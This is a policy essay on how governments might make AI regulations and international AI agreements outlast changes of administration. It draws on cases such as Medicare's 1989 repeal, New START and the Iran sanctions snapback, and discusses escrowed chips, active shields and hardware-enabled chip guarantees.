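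Broad support can also vanish quickly. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged them for the new benefit. The richest had to pay up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay that much, and about a year later Congress repealed the law by large margins. An AI law could be vulnerable in the same way if companies and users noticed its costs before anyone could see what it had prevented.

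A president can also avoid a duty to involve Congress by arguing that the duty does not apply. The War Powers Resolution generally requires a president who enters hostilities without approval to end them within 60 days, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". Patell and Guest suggest that presidents should have to consult Congress before using AI-derived weapons in a first strike. They warn that an earlier bill on consultation covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An autonomous weapons attack that ended within a day might meet neither condition.

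### Bodies and groups with a stake in the policy

Congress can give an AI testing body its own legal duties, leadership and budget, so that a new president cannot close or redirect it with an order. Around 1970, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission successfully challenged racial discrimination at work, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development failed to do the same for segregated housing, despite support from the courts. Patashnik and Zelizer say the department failed partly because it had less independence and was more exposed to a backlash.

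Legal independence has limits, however. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions whose statutes allowed dismissal only for cause. Congress can also deny a body the money it needs without changing its mandate.

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied what happened to federal programmes after Congress created them. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, the study found that a spending programme had about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and the risk slowly fell after that. About nine in ten programmes would therefore reach their tenth year. The risk was higher when the parties' strength in Congress had changed since the programme began.

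These odds probably overstate an AI regulator's chances of survival. Spending programmes, unlike regulators, give money to people who would miss it. Berry and colleagues also found that restructuring was common, so many of the programmes that survived did so in a different form. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, a formal study of when politicians abolish agencies, predicts that the risk of abolition rises before it falls, because politicians close an agency only after learning what it does. An AI regulator that survives a new president's first year may still be in danger in the second.

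A policy is safer if companies or agencies come to depend on it. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argues that lasting reforms create new supporters and destroy the arrangements opponents relied on. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it set an end date for the agency that had protected them from competition. The 1986 tax reform, by contrast, left the procedures for tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists won back many of the loopholes it had closed.

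*How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes the mixed results of reforming federal purchasing. The reform won over new technology suppliers and abolished a forum where losing bidders could challenge contracts. But the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from encouraging officials to take risks.

An AI testing law could win supporters of this kind. Two of the federal bills of December 2026 would have independent organisations evaluate models, and those organisations would lose business if a new president ended the requirement. Large AI companies that had already paid to comply might also want to keep a rule that burdens newer competitors. However, these groups might defend the tests even after the tests stop being useful.

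A pause on AI training would have few such supporters. Its benefits would be spread across everyone, while AI companies, their investors and their suppliers would all gain from ending it.

Supporters also need time to organise. Medicare was running within a year of becoming law. The Social Security Act of 1935 set its first regular pensions for 1942, but Congress moved the date up to 1940 when a rival programme that already paid benefits became more popular. The 18-month delay in the proposed SAFE AI Act could leave little time to build support before the next president takes office.

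### Short terms and notice periods

Governments could also divide a long agreement into a series of short ones. Suppose an agreement between the United States and China runs from July 2029 to July 2033 and then needs renewal. A president who takes office in January 2033 has six months to decide whether to renew it. A president who does so has made the promise personally and would face the full political penalty for breaking it. In the earlier example, that full penalty would have been enough to make the successor keep the inherited promise.

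The New START nuclear treaty happened to have almost this timing. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after Biden took office. Trump's administration and Russia had failed to agree on an extension, but two days before the deadline, Biden and Russia extended it for five years.

A reluctant government can also let an agreement lapse at renewal without breaking its word, so voters and foreign governments have no broken promise to punish. Short terms therefore suit promises that bring benefits in every period, such as an exchange of test results. A pause that brings benefits only after ten years could lapse at any renewal date before then.

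A notice period allows a new government to leave but gives the other side time to protect itself. The period should last at least as long as the other side needs to restart its own AI programme. In one version of Gan's example, the leading country needs one month, so the four months Finke recommends would be ample. If the staff had found other jobs and the chips had gone elsewhere, four months might be too short. A notice period also fails if the withdrawing government ignores it or spends the time secretly preparing to race.

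### The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had no withdrawal clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025). It relied instead on a penalty that could start automatically. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran but kept a procedure, called "snapback", for restoring them.

The Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran. Snapback got around this by requiring a vote to keep the sanctions off:

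1. A country in the deal notified the Council that it believed another was guilty of "significant non-performance". The resolution did not define the term, so the accuser decided, as FDD (2020), a Washington institute that opposed the deal, explained.

2. The notification started a 30-day clock.

3. To stop the clock, the Council had to adopt a resolution that continued the sanctions relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto it.

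4. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions returned after 30 days without another vote.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the process of reimposing UN sanctions on Iran. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

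All three European countries had changed leaders since 2015, but their new governments could still use a penalty their predecessors had negotiated, without needing new agreement from Russia or China. An automatic penalty can therefore remain usable after the people who designed it leave office.

But snapback did not preserve the deal, because it could punish only Iran. The United States withdrew first, in 2018, and faced no such penalty. Davenport (2025) recounts in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that Iran kept to its commitments for a time and then resumed prohibited activities. An AI agreement would need a penalty that also applied to a great power whose new president withdrew.

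Governments also disputed the use of the trigger. In August 2020 Trump's first administration tried to restore the sanctions on its own. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution named the United States as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. Other Council members replied that a country that had left the deal had no standing to use the mechanism (Davenport, 2020, *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran*). In 2025 Russia, China and Iran rejected the European attempt too. Even when sanctions return automatically in law, they still depend on governments to enforce them.

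The penalty also did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran said it would suspend an arrangement, made less than three weeks earlier, for restarting inspections. In December 2025 the UN's political affairs chief reported that there was still no agreement on the way forward (DiCarlo 2025, *Remarks to the Security Council on Non-proliferation*).

### Escrow, locked weapons and automatic losses

Patell and Guest look for penalties that could restrain even a country with a decisive strategic advantage. As with audience costs, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, and the government must be able to avoid it by keeping its word. The penalty must also be large enough to deter the most aggressive likely successor, who may gain far more from breaking the promise than the present government would.

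One way to create the penalty is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and can keep or destroy it if the promise is broken. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If a later president broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Voters may forgive a new president for breaking a predecessor's promise, but the United States would still lose the chips.

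If the escrow ends on a fixed date, a government can wait until it gets its property back and then break the promise. Leaving the chips abroad indefinitely avoids this, but their importance will shrink. If American computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, chips that make up 20 per cent of it at first will make up only 1.25 per cent after two years. Each new president would have to keep sending more, which is itself a promise that a successor could drop.

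The host might also give in to American pressure, or its own government might change. If there is only a 50% chance that the host would act, the chips have to be worth twice as much to have the same effect. A country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, although the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival.

The biggest difficulty is how much a government could gain from dominance. Patell and Guest point out that AI could make a country so rich that a sum that seems enormous today would later seem trivial. An escrow large enough to matter then might be larger than any government would accept now. They suggest adding to the escrow as the economy grows, or filling it with things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But the risk of losing artefacts seems unlikely to deter a government that could dominate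 the world.

The penalty for breaking more ordinary promises can be much smaller. A government gains little when it stops sharing test results, so a modest automatic loss might be enough to deter it.

Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A new government could not use them to strike first. The locks already on nuclear weapons guard against unauthorised use by individuals but do not restrain the military as a whole. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and inspectors could rule out secret replacements that could fire first.

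The weapons would also have to recognise an attack, and each side would have reason to propose defining an attack as something it knew how to fake. A simpler lock could disable a missile if it entered a rival's airspace, since the missile would need to detect only its own position.

Their third idea is an automatic loss of the country's own assets, for example through a switch that cuts power to its military data centres if it strikes first. This needs no foreign host. But a false alarm could cripple the country's defences, and a rival would have reason to cause one. An override would reduce that danger, but a new president could use it to escape the penalty.

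Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today, and they think it is far from obvious that it should.

### Rules built into AI chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a lock that could cover a wider range of AI commitments. A second processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, would verify how people had used the chip and could block forbidden uses. If two countries had agreed to limit the size of training runs and a new president withdrew one of them from the agreement, that country's existing chips would still be unable to exceed the limit.

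Neither country would trust a lock that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each country could supply its own processor, and that the device could shut down if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000 and 1,000 devices had been compromised, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one compromised device (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63).

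A determined government could still build chips without the lock or use chips stockpiled before the agreement. Both would take effort, and inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies might notice. The locks would therefore do more to give other countries long notice of a breach than to prevent one permanently.

The technology is not ready. Designers could start from the security features in some commercial chips or from open-source projects such as OpenTitan. But most commercial designs are built to resist much weaker attackers than a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate from the previous year that the full technology might take "several years" to develop, so a president who signed an AI agreement in 2029 could not count on having it.

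### The case against binding successors

Any device that protects a good commitment can also protect a bad one. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should lapse after 19 years, by which time most of the adults who had accepted it would be dead. Voters who elect a government to change AI policy have a similar complaint if the previous government has made that policy impossible to change. Madison replied that one generation often takes on obligations to benefit the next, and that government would be unstable if laws expired frequently.

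A government that doesn't bind its successor with promises can still leave it fewer choices, because no later government can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights. A pause lets the successor decide whether to release them. This argument justifies binding successors to promises that prevent irreversible harm, but not to every rule about AI.

Binding a successor is also risky because knowledge about AI changes quickly. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for making AI systems' behavior permanent could lock in poorly chosen or malicious principles as easily as good ones. A common answer is a review clause, which keeps the purpose of a promise fixed but requires officials to revisit the details on a schedule. Aarne and Petrie accept that technical thresholds will always be imperfect and want governments to monitor and renegotiate them.

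Biden's 2023 reporting rule set its threshold at 10^26 training operations, on the assumption that models trained with more computing power would be more capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched leading American reasoning models on many tests. DeepSeek had built it on a model that took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The rule would not have applied to DeepSeek, but an American company could have used similar methods and avoided reporting.

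A permanent threshold would therefore have missed some capable models. But a review clause in Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. Trump revoked the order before the department had done so. His voluntary testing arrangement of 2026 avoids the old threshold's weakness by selecting models for their cyber abilities. The reasons for requiring companies to report still applied even though the threshold was outdated.

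California's law on frontier models uses the same threshold and has its own review clause. State officials must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. Any update would still require the legislature to act.

The default when a review ends without agreement matters a great deal. If the rule lapses, a government that dislikes it can end it just by stalling, but if it continues, an outdated version can survive because one side benefits from it. Aarne and Petrie discuss a compromise for rules built into chips, in which updates expire after a limited time, governments can extend them during a disagreement, and a basic set of rules serves as a fallback.

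Review clauses do less to answer the democratic objection. If Biden had been able to lock in his reporting duty, one president's decision would have overridden the next election, which Trump won after his party promised to repeal the order. Reviewing the threshold would not have satisfied voters who wanted the duty gone. A lock would have been easier to defend if both parties had voted for the duty and a later Congress could still repeal it.
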